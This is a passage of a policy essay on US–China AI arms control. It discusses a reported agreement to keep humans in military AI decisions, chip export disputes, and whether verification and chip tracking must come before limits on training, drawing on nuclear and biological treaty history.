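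A day later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how such an agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

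None of these commitments limits training, and the announcements don't provide for inspections. The incident channel can still be useful, because a warning helps the country that receives it even if the sender has kept other incidents quiet. It could also prevent delays like the one in Australia, where OpenAI's report of a breach sat unread in a public inbox. A promise about military decisions is hard to check without inspections, because a strike that a person approved looks the same from outside as one that nobody approved.

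Export controls are a further obstacle. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips remained unresolved. If China declared all its chips, it might reveal smuggled ones to the United States, which had banned their sale. A shared register would probably need an amnesty for chips already in China.

### Must verification come first?

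The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that AI arms control will fail without a way to check commitments. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, holds that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is also constrained. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 supports both arguments, because it has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining.

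Others put more weight on politics. Panda and McKeon write that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political rather than technical, though they still want engineers to prepare before an opportunity arises. Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often replace missing technology. Two governments that badly wanted an agreement could exchange inspectors now and install better equipment later. The IAEA's powers also grew in stages, with a major expansion in 1997, almost three decades after countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

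How soon an agreement between states needs working checks depends on how much harm a violation would do. If one side fails to report an incident, the other is not much worse off. But if one side secretly trains a far more powerful model while the other has paused training, the damage might be impossible to undo, so a limit on training needs working checks from its first day.

States should start tracking chips without waiting for either kind of agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if inspectors followed every new chip, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Each year without tracking adds to the number of chips they would have to find in that search.

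Governments can also limit an agreement to what they can check. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed only in the number of on-site inspections allowed each year. The United States wanted seven, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Later that year they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could largely detect from outside the other's territory, and left out underground tests. An AI agreement could similarly begin with the largest data centres, but the smaller sites it left out would become more dangerous as algorithms improved.
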